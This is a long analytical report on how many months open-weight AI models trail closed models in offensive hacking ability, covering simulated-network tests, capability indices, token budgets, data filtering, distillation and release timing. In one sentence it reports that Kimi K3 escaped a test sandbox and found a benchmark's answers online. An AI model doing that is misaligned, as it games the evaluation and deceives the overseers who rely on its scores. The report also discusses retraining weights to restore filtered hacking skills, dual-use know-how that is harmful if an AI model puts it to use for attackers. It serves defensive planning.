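There were too few runs to show which model is better. A model that finishes 3 runs in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if Mythos 5's true success rate were 50% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's only 20%, Kimi would still match or beat it about one time in nine with ten runs each. The similar averages make a gap that large less likely, but AISI does not rule out a modest one.

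AISI judged from these results that the gap it had measured in July had "broadly held". Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, which matches the time between Mythos 5's release in June and Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, so the lag to their release was nearer five months.

The lag could be even longer, because AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026, and an earlier closed model may have been about as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview could have done as well on the new ranges in April, the lag should be measured from then, which would make it about seven months to the release of the weights. Running Mythos Preview on the Doing Life ranges would show whether it could.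 Either way, the lag falls within the 4 to 7 months that AISI had estimated in July.

The lag stayed about the same, but unrestricted actors could do much more once it had passed, a change that a planner tracking only the number of months would have missed. In July an open-weight model could occasionally get through a weakly defended network. By November one could occasionally get through a network with the basic protections that governments recommend to small firms, including antivirus software that it had to work around.

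AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. Kimi refused none of the tasks. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the testers needed no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). The two models were about equal in AISI's test, but an ordinary criminal could have got much more help from Kimi, even before its weights were public.

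The model did not refuse, even though Moonshot said that it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported at the launch. Maier says the reduction targeted the model's ability to write working exploits, which AISI did not test separately here. The ranges therefore don't show whether the reduction worked, only that the model could still attack a simulated company.

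Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, but a criminal would also have to pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, a completed attack would cost $140 on Doing Life, where three runs in ten succeeded, and $420 on the advanced range, where one in ten did. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since a failing model can go on until it runs out of tokens. Even so, these prices would not deter many criminals.

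As on The Last Ones, nobody responded to the intrusion on the Doing Life ranges, though a defender who noticed it might have stopped it. Setting off an alert carried no penalty, and the networks had no cloud services. These simplifications make the absolute success rates too high as a guide to real companies, but their effect on the lag is less clear. If the open-weight and closed models are equally likely to set off alerts, an active defender would hold both back and the lag might not change much. If the open-weight model makes more failed attempts on its way through the network, a defender would catch it more often, and the lag against well-monitored companies would be longer than AISI measured. The undefended ranges are more realistic for a small firm with no security staff.

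### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but the designers of Zero Energy knew of no way through, so a model had to discover one.

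OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both solved Zero Energy in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

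| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | – | – |

The Astra models treated the network as a research problem, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) contrasts this with simply applying known techniques. That difference may explain why the older models failed so completely, since known techniques usually work on planted weaknesses and Zero Energy had none.

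Kimi K3.1 Pro might still succeed occasionally despite its twelve failures, since a model with a true success rate of one in ten would fail twelve times in a row about 28% of the time. But the gap between it and the Astra models is far too large to be due to chance. At the end of 2026, closed models could dependably compromise a network with good security and no known weaknesses, while the best open-weight model tested never succeeded. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

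Zero Energy shares most of the limits of the easier ranges. It had automated security controls but no security team watching the network, so the models did not have to avoid detection or keep their access while someone tried to remove them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

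A misconfiguration also gave the Astra models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold. Their success is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a hardened network than of their ability to break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version of the range. The distinction matters for estimating the lag because open-weight models might match the Astra models at one skill well before the other.

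The Astra models also make the starting date unusually clear on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to succeed there, and it succeeded every time it finished a run. The lags for first success and for reliable success therefore both start with its release, rather than with GPT-6.2 Astra's in November or AISI's publication on 1 December. On The Last Ones, closed models went from no successes to three in ten and then to six or seven in ten over several months, so the starting date depends on the success rate chosen. Open-weight models may catch up more gradually on Zero Energy. If the first one to complete it does so once in twelve attempts, the lag for first success will end while the lag for reliable success keeps growing.

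## Capability indices and trend lines

GLM-5.3 was about two months behind the closed frontier on CyberGym and eight months behind on Irregular's long scenarios. To get a single figure, several organisations combine the results of many tests into one index and plot the closed frontier's score over time. They can then find when the frontier had the score that an open-weight model has now. An index uses more evidence than any one test, but the choices made in building it can change the estimated lag by months.

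### Many tests on one scale

A plain average of test scores would mislead, because tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken exactly the same ones. A model that happened to take the easy tests would come out ahead. CAISI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

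> p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the recorded results. A model that attempted only hard tasks is not penalized, because other models' failures on those tasks raise the tasks' estimated difficulty.

CAISI reports ability in points on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4 and solves the task 71% of the time, while a model 100 points higher solves it 31% of the time.

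The method can also estimate a model's score on problems it hasn't attempted. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on only some of the 285 hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive and used the fitted scale to estimate its score on the rest.

But the formula gives each model a single ability score, and hacking involves several abilities. On ExploitBench, the browser test, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On the hardest CTF-Archive puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 71% to 66%. The two models' positions on a combined scale therefore depend partly on how many tasks of each kind CAISI included.

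### Reading a score back to a date

The simplest way to turn a score into a lag is to look up the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counting only publicly available closed models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags at release varied a lot between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

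The closed frontier rises in steps under this method, because nothing changes between releases. The alternative is to fit a line through the steps. CAISI draws a straight line through the American frontier models, counting a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier one from the same country. The line starts with OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, because frontier models then began to reason at length before answering. An analyst can read a lag from any such line:

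> lag = (frontier score on the line − open-weight model's score) ÷ points the line rises per month

In a hypothetical example, if the line rises 40 points a month and an open-weight model is 200 points below it, the lag is five months. The calculation is the same for any index. Using a line reduces the influence of a single closed model's unusually high score, but it assumes steady progress. CAISI also draws a band around its line to show which other straight lines would fit the data nearly as well, and a wide band means a wide range of possible dates.

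CAISI's summary names the closest older model but doesn't give the lag in months. For GLM-5.2's hacking ability, that model was Opus 4.6, as in AISI's matched comparison, so the lag was again about four months.

UK AISI and CAISI warn that the confidence interval for Kimi K3's estimate is wider than those for the other models. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and its place on the scale comes from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. On the invented line above, an interval of 100 points either way would span five months.

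Even a wide interval may understate the uncertainty. It allows for luck on the tasks that Kimi K3 attempted, but a test of browser exploits doesn't measure skill at other kinds of hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, but it once completed The Last Ones, which no closed model had done before April. Its index score may therefore understate its ability to attack company networks, and a lag based on that score may be too long.

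### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a version of its Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity. In October 2026 Barry put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on this index. CAISI had also ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

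| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.4, the closed frontier in March, and slightly lower than Mythos Preview, the closed frontier in April. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Counting back from August gives a lag of a little over five months from GPT-5.4 or a little over four from Mythos Preview, both within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. Most of the apparent disagreement between Epoch and AISI comes from the two months between August and October, when GLM-5.3 was already available and no open-weight model had overtaken it.

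The planning rule should use the August count. A defender who adds seven months to the date of a closed model's result would expect unrestricted actors to have the ability about two months after they could first download it. The October figure instead measures the age of the best closed model that an attacker could match today.

Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are three points apart, so a modest correction could move the match to an earlier model.

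An index score is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model. GLM-5.3 was 11 points below the best closed models in October. In Epoch's offline tests, it still built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The same approach failed on Chrome. A planner who needs to know when criminals will be able to attack a browser has to find out which score, if any, corresponds to that ability.

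### Does hacking lag more than general ability?

Open-weight developers seem to be further behind in hacking than in general capability. Epoch AI's cyber index gives a lag of 6 to 7 months, while its general index gives 3 months in October 2025 and an average of 4 months for January to May 2026.

Much of that difference comes from how Epoch counted. The general figure uses Epoch's lenient match rule, and with central estimates instead it was six months. The cyber figure drops to four or five months when counted to GLM-5.3's release. Counted this way, hacking doesn't lag more than general capability, but the comparison is rough because the general figure is an average over five months and the cyber figure describes a single model.

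The general index also gives some evidence that four months is a low estimate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the average score gap of 8 points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

It helps to compare the same open-weight model on both kinds of ability:

| Open-weight model | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
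|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months (Raschka) | Nearly 5 months (AISI's ranges) |

GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier in overall ability than in hacking. CAISI matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability to a model released two months later. By contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro was much closer to the frontier in general ability than on AISI's simulated networks, though those figures come from different testers using different methods.

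One reason for the split may be post-training, the training developers do after building the base model. It produced all of GLM-5.3's gains. The title of Z.ai's announcement, as quoted by noze, called the model's hacking ability "emergent", which suggests that it came from training for coding. Moonshot, by contrast, said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities. If post-training matters this much, the hacking lag can be longer or shorter than the general one, depending on what each developer chooses to work on.

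There are still reasons to expect a longer average lag in hacking than in general ability. Open-weight models have tended to fall behind on long attacks, whereas a general index contains many short questions. Closed frontier models also seem to have improved more in hacking than in general ability in spring 2026. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score rose by 5 points on Epoch's cyber index and by 2 on the general one, though points on the two indices may not be comparable.

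### How far the scores themselves move

The general index draws on more data than the cyber index, but even its scores are uncertain enough to change the estimated lag. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The interval around GLM-5.1's score ran from 147.6 to 157.1. The low end is about level with the score of OpenAI's o3, which was a year older than GLM-5.1, and the high end is nearly level with that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was one month older.

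The real uncertainty is smaller than that, because the models' errors are probably correlated. GPT-5.4 Pro's interval ran from 155 to 165, but a change in the estimates that raised its score would tend to raise the other model's too. Epoch accounts for this by comparing the models within each redraw.

Old scores can also change when Epoch updates the index. Epoch kept GPT-5 at 150, but o3 rose from 144 in the October 2025 data to 147 in the May 2026 data. The later data combine each model's settings into one score, which may explain some of the change. The index rose by about one and a half points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so a three-point difference corresponds to roughly two months of lag.

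In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which calculates how probable each possible score is given the test results. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being better than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being better than Fable 5.1. Planners could use the same calculation to find the chance that an open-weight model has already matched a particular closed one, which would be more useful to them than a lag that depends on how strict the match rule is.

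### Task-length horizons

Points on an index have no meaning outside it. Some researchers instead measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. They see how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. That length is the model's task-length horizon at 50% success.

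Lyptus Research did this for hacking in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. It used tasks from seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks for which ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to the leading models of February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of a little over three hours. The frontier horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.

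Lyptus also found that GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. This lag is separate from the time the closed frontier takes to double its horizon, which is also 5.7 months. Open-weight models could be one month or two years behind a frontier whose horizon doubles at that rate.

The two quantities are connected through the ratio between the horizons. If the closed frontier doubles its horizon every D months, then in t months it multiplies it by 2^(t/D). The lag is the value of t at which this growth equals the ratio of the closed horizon to the open one:

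> lag = doubling time × log2(closed task-length horizon ÷ open task-length horizon)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the two models. When the lag equals the doubling time, that number is one. On this trend, GLM-5 could therefore handle tasks of roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as those the frontier model could handle.

The choice of trend matters as much as the ratio. AISI estimates a faster trend, with the time horizon for hacking tasks doubling every 4.7 months.

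| Closed horizon compared with open | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | 1.5 months | 1.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Twice as long | 4.7 months | 5.7 months | 9.8 months |
| Four times as long | 9.4 months | 11.4 months | 19.6 months |

Lyptus's slowest estimate, the long-run one, includes several years in which models could do very little hacking and improved more slowly. Its estimate for the period since 2024 fits current models better, for the same reason that CAISI starts its line at o1. Using the long-run estimate would make the calculated lag 70% longer, even though the models are the same.

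### A larger token budget can outweigh the lag

A model's horizon also depends on its token budget. Lyptus took the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed and ran them again with 10 million tokens each, five times the original budget. The model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, and the formula converts that increase into time:

> 5.7 × log2(10.5 ÷ 3.1) = 5.7 × 1.76 = about 10 months

The closed frontier would have needed ten months to improve that much at the original budget. That is nearly twice GLM-5's whole lag.

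Unequal budgets could therefore produce almost any result. Lyptus's rerun concerned GPT-5.3 Codex, and GLM-5 might gain more or less from extra tokens. If it gained the same amount, the lag would come out as follows:

| Closed model's budget | Open-weight model's budget | Calculated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5.7 months |
| Five times larger | Original | About 16 months |
| Original | Five times larger | Open-weight model about 4 months ahead |

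The rerun probably overstates the effect of the larger token budget. It repeated only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, and the model might have solved some of them on a second attempt with the original budget. Running every task afresh at both budgets would separate the two effects. But even half the measured gain, counted in doublings, would correspond to five months, or nearly the whole lag.

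Testers usually avoid the simplest version of this mistake by giving both models the same budget, as AISI did on its single tasks. Comparing results from different testers is harder because they may count tokens differently. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens on CTF-Archive, counting output in full, new input at 25% and repeated input at 2%, so its budget can cover far more text than a million ordinary tokens.

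Comparing models at equal token budgets can still mislead planners, because criminals budget in money. V4-Pro was so much cheaper than the closed model it matched on AISI's single tasks that a criminal could give it five times as many tokens and still spend less. If a planner measures the lag from the date of a closed model's result on a small budget, and open-weight users can afford a large one, defenders will have less time than the planner calculated.

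### When the frontier jumps

Every lag estimated from a trend line assumes that the closed frontier advances at a fairly regular pace. In April 2026 it advanced much faster, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even AISI's trend of a doubling every 4.7 months. AISI describes their gains on long attacks as some of the largest it has seen.

A single early release can make defensible estimates of the same open-weight model's lag range from 4.7 to 9.4 months. Suppose the closed frontier has a horizon of four hours and the best open-weight model has a horizon of two hours. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the lag is 4.7 months. A developer then releases a closed model with a horizon of eight hours, a full doubling ahead of schedule. The closed horizon is now four times the open one, so the formula gives a lag of 9.4 months. If the analyst refits the trend with the new model included and the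 doubling time falls to four months, the formula gives eight months. But the open-weight model has not changed, and neither has the date when the closed frontier passed two hours, so counting from that date still gives 4.7 months.

The lookup method gives the right answer about the past here, but a planner mostly cares about how long open-weight models will take to reach eight hours. If they keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will need two doublings, or 9.4 months. In that case, the formula overstates how far behind the open-weight model has been but gives a reasonable forecast of the wait for the new ability. The wait will be shorter if open-weight developers make a similar jump.

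Results from the summer of 2026 support the shorter lag, at least for first successes. Open-weight models first succeeded on The Last Ones and on browser exploits three to five months after closed frontier models did, but took longer to perform reliably.

On Epoch's cyber index, the same gain in points can correspond to very different lengths of time. The closed frontier rose from 157 to 165 in the five weeks between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, then gained only 6 more points by late October. If an open-weight developer's best score rose from 158 to 164, the closed model it matched would be less than five weeks newer than before. The next few points could move that match forward by months, so the measured lag would shrink quickly even if the developer kept improving at the same speed.

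Another such jump may already have happened in general ability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Bogaart and colleagues note that this score was higher than the trend for reasoning models predicted, but that it is a single data point. An analyst fitting a new trend has to decide how much weight to give it, and that decision will change the calculated lag of every open-weight model, even those released months ago.

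## Release decisions that lengthen or shorten the lag

The lag depends partly on how fast open-weight developers improve their models and partly on when companies release what they have already built. A closed developer can keep a finished model to itself or share it only with selected partners. An open-weight developer can sell hosted access for a while before publishing the weights, or train the model to be worse at hacking.

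### Hosted access first, weights soon after

The table sets three open-weight releases of 2026 beside the closed models that first showed the same ability.

| Open-weight model and what it matched | Closed model, limited access | Closed model, public release | Hosted launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3: one complete run of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, April | 16 July | 27 July |
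| GLM-5.3: code execution on several browser bugs | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Claude Fable 5, June | 14 August | Due by 28 August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro: Mythos 5's results on AISI's newer ranges | Mythos 5, June | Claude Fable 5, June | 24 October | 5 November |

Fable 5's customers never got the full ability, because Anthropic passed flagged hacking requests to a weaker model.

In all three cases the developer sold access first and scheduled the weights for no more than two weeks later. Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and Forkast reports that they came out that day. Z.ai started by offering GLM-5.3 to subscribers to its coding service and promised the weights within two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot published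 K3.1 Pro's weights on schedule. The table gives the K3.1 Pro dates in China time, when it was still 23 October and 4 November in America.

Two weeks adds little to a lag of 4 to 7 months, but it can help defenders somewhat. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had already found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, about half of them of medium severity or worse. If a developer reports such flaws before publishing the weights, maintainers can fix some of them before anyone searches for them with a private copy. The projects here have an average of nine new flaws each, and two weeks isn't long to fix that many. Subscribers could also have started looking for the same flaws on 14 August, so the delay protects people only if the company watches what its subscribers do.

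A model's size may delay attackers longer if they have little money. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. 问舟 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too large for practically any single consumer machine. GLM-5.3 is about a quarter the size of K3.1 Pro. A criminal who wants to run K3.1 Pro privately has to rent a lot of hardware. If they use a copy hosted by another company, that company could notice the misuse, as with a closed model.

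### What Moonshot's data filter removed

Moonshot also tried to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the model. According to Maier, the company saw the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rise steadily during training and traced this to two sources. One was security content in the general data used midway through training. The other was a set of security exercises used in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever works as a model attempts tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

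It then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve code execution with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

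| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filter | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple, such as 42. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the filter. Luck could easily explain a difference that small, since a model that solves 17 of 21 tasks could have a true success rate from about 60% to 92%.

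If the whole difference is real, K3.1 Pro would have solved 12 more tasks than K3 without the filter and solved 10 more with it, so the filter undid one-sixth of the improvement. Moonshot launched the two models 100 days apart. If the ability grew steadily over that time, one-sixth of the improvement corresponds to about 17 days, only a little longer than the wait between hosted launch and weights. An attacker might recover some of the loss just by making a fourth or fifth attempt.

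Moonshot's comparison is useful because it tested two versions of the same model, one trained on the security data and one not, and developers rarely publish such tests. It supports the claim that filtering lowers exploit ability somewhat, but it can't show how much of the loss was skill. If the removed material included write-ups of the vulnerabilities on the test, the unfiltered version may have memorized some answers. The model may also have been able to look answers up, since Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Outsiders can't check either possibility because the test is unpublished.

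The 81% is also weak evidence about the hardest targets. K3 achieved code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 browser bugs in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test must be much easier. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would give a better idea of what the filter did.

Even a filter that works well on one model delays attackers little if they can download another. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash did slightly better than the filtered K3.1 Pro. Judging by this test, the filter probably did not delay attackers who were free to use either model.

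#### Whether later training could restore the ability

Someone with the weights could try to retrain the model on the kind of security data Moonshot filtered out. AISI's work with EleutherAI found that filtering resists hostile retraining much better than safeguards added afterwards, but the circumstances here are less favourable. The filtered model can still write most of the exploits on the test, so retraining would build on an existing skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 already knew about security. The unfiltered version also shows that the same base can reach 90.5% when the security data is included.

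Retraining a model of this size takes money and skill that petty criminals don't have. But only one capable group needs to do it, because that group can then publish the retrained model. Z.ai took about two months to turn GLM-5.2 into the far more capable GLM-5.3 through further training alone. That is a poor guide to how long a small group would need to restore one skill, because Z.ai is a well-equipped company and was trying to improve the whole model.

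AISI tested the filtered model on the ranges, and it still performed comparably to Mythos 5. AISI did not have the unfiltered version for comparison, so the filter may have lengthened the lag on the ranges slightly or not at all, but the lag stayed within AISI's 4 to 7 months.

#### Moonshot's release rule

Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot aims not to push the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability with its open weights. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

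If every open-weight developer followed that rule, the lag could not fall much below three months. AISI has measured a longer lag than that, so the rule would not have changed the lag in 2026. The rule also sets no upper limit on how capable an open-weight model may be, so as closed models improve, it allows developers to release steadily more dangerous weights, provided they wait long enough. Moonshot also uses its own test to decide whether it has complied.

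### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The recordings can include long tasks in which the stronger model uses tools, makes mistakes and corrects them. This can save a lot of time, because a weak model learning by trial and error may fail thousands of times before it succeeds at a hard task, and the recordings give it successful examples to learn from at the start.

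American officials say that Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If so, Moonshot had at most six or seven weeks to collect the outputs and train on them, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training than in the earlier, more expensive stage. That pattern would fit distillation, because a stronger model's answers mainly help with post-training.

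If distillation works this well, it could cut the lag to the time needed to copy a newly released model. But a developer can copy only what appears in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain very little exploit work. UK AISI and CAISI switched these safeguards off for their tests, so the American models displayed exploit skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

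The explanation is plausible, but K3's weak exploit score doesn't prove it. K3 might have scored badly because Moonshot gave it little security training, whether or not it copied another model. K3.1 Pro supports this reading. Its score on Moonshot's in-house test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% in 100 days, with most of the security data removed, and Moonshot attributes the model's gains to its own reinforcement learning. Z.ai got similar results from more training on coding. Apparently, open-weight developers can build exploit skill without copying it.

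K3 was better at long attacks. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 reached the same point about half a year later. Irregular credits K3 with keeping track of an attack, reading its tools' output correctly and recovering from failed approaches. A model could learn these skills from recordings of ordinary programming work, which no hacking classifier would block. So distillation may well shorten the lag for attacks on company networks much more than for browser exploits.

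The White House argued in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this with results from the benchmark of unpublished vulnerabilities. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6, as did Qwen 3.6 Plus from Alibaba, a Chinese company that faces the same allegation. A small Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, though its predecessor could not complete the test.

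Lebovic ran each scenario only once per model, so the exact order means little. The allegations may also be wrong, in which case the results are not evidence about distillation. But if they are right, a model trained on another model's answers can surpass it, because the developer can continue with its own training. The newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM-5.1, so no open-weight model moved ahead of the frontier.

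Blocking closed models' hacking answers probably removes a shortcut for open-weight developers, but planners would be unwise to assume that it keeps hacking skill out of open-weight models. GLM-5.3 reached code execution on several browser bugs less than five months after Mythos Preview, a model that Z.ai had no ordinary way to query.

### When closed developers hold a model back

A closed developer can remove the shortcut completely by not releasing the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and offered no model of that class to the public until June. The delay affects both the measured lag and the real one, and it can lengthen one while shortening the other.

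For example, the lag for GLM-5.3's browser exploits depends on the starting date, although Z.ai's progress is the same in each case. The lag is just over four and a half months from the limited release of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the date when Z.ai had promised the weights, but less than three months from the public release of Fable 5. Anthropic's staff must have known of the ability before April, so the lag would be longer still if counted from their first internal result.

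The effect of holding a model back for longer depends on whether open-weight developers slow down as a result. Suppose a closed developer delays public release by h months, and this makes the open-weight match come s months later than it otherwise would:

> change in lag counted from the internal result = + s
>
> change in lag counted from public release = s − h

Suppose a developer finds a hacking ability in a model in January and releases the model in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The lag is eight months from the internal result and five from public release. If the developer instead waits until July to release, and this delays the open-weight match by a month, the lags become nine months and three. Unrestricted actors wait a month longer for the ability, but anyone who measures from public release will see the lag fall by two months and may conclude that open-weight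 developers have sped up.

The size of s is hard to estimate. Withholding a model prevents distillation and keeps rivals from studying its behaviour. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results in April, so other developers knew that the ability was within reach. They could also work towards it through general training in coding, which gave Moonshot's and Z.ai's models much of their hacking ability. My best estimate from the 2026 record is that s is well below h, but we can't observe what would have happened that year if Mythos Preview had been on public sale.

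Another company can cancel the effect of withholding a model by releasing one with similar abilities. Like Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in some runs, and OpenAI put it on general sale in the same month that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. GPT-5.5 was far weaker than Mythos Preview at browser exploits, so Anthropic's decision to withhold its model mattered more there.

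If a developer never releases a closed model, a lag counted from public releases has no starting date. An open-weight model could then be the first with that hacking ability that anyone outside a laboratory sees, and defenders would get no warning from the public record. Moonshot's rule would help defenders here if the company followed it strictly. The rule compares new weights with closed models that are already public, so Moonshot could not use a private model to justify publishing an equally capable one.

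### Export rules and Western open-weight models

Governments can also affect when developers release weights. On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities.

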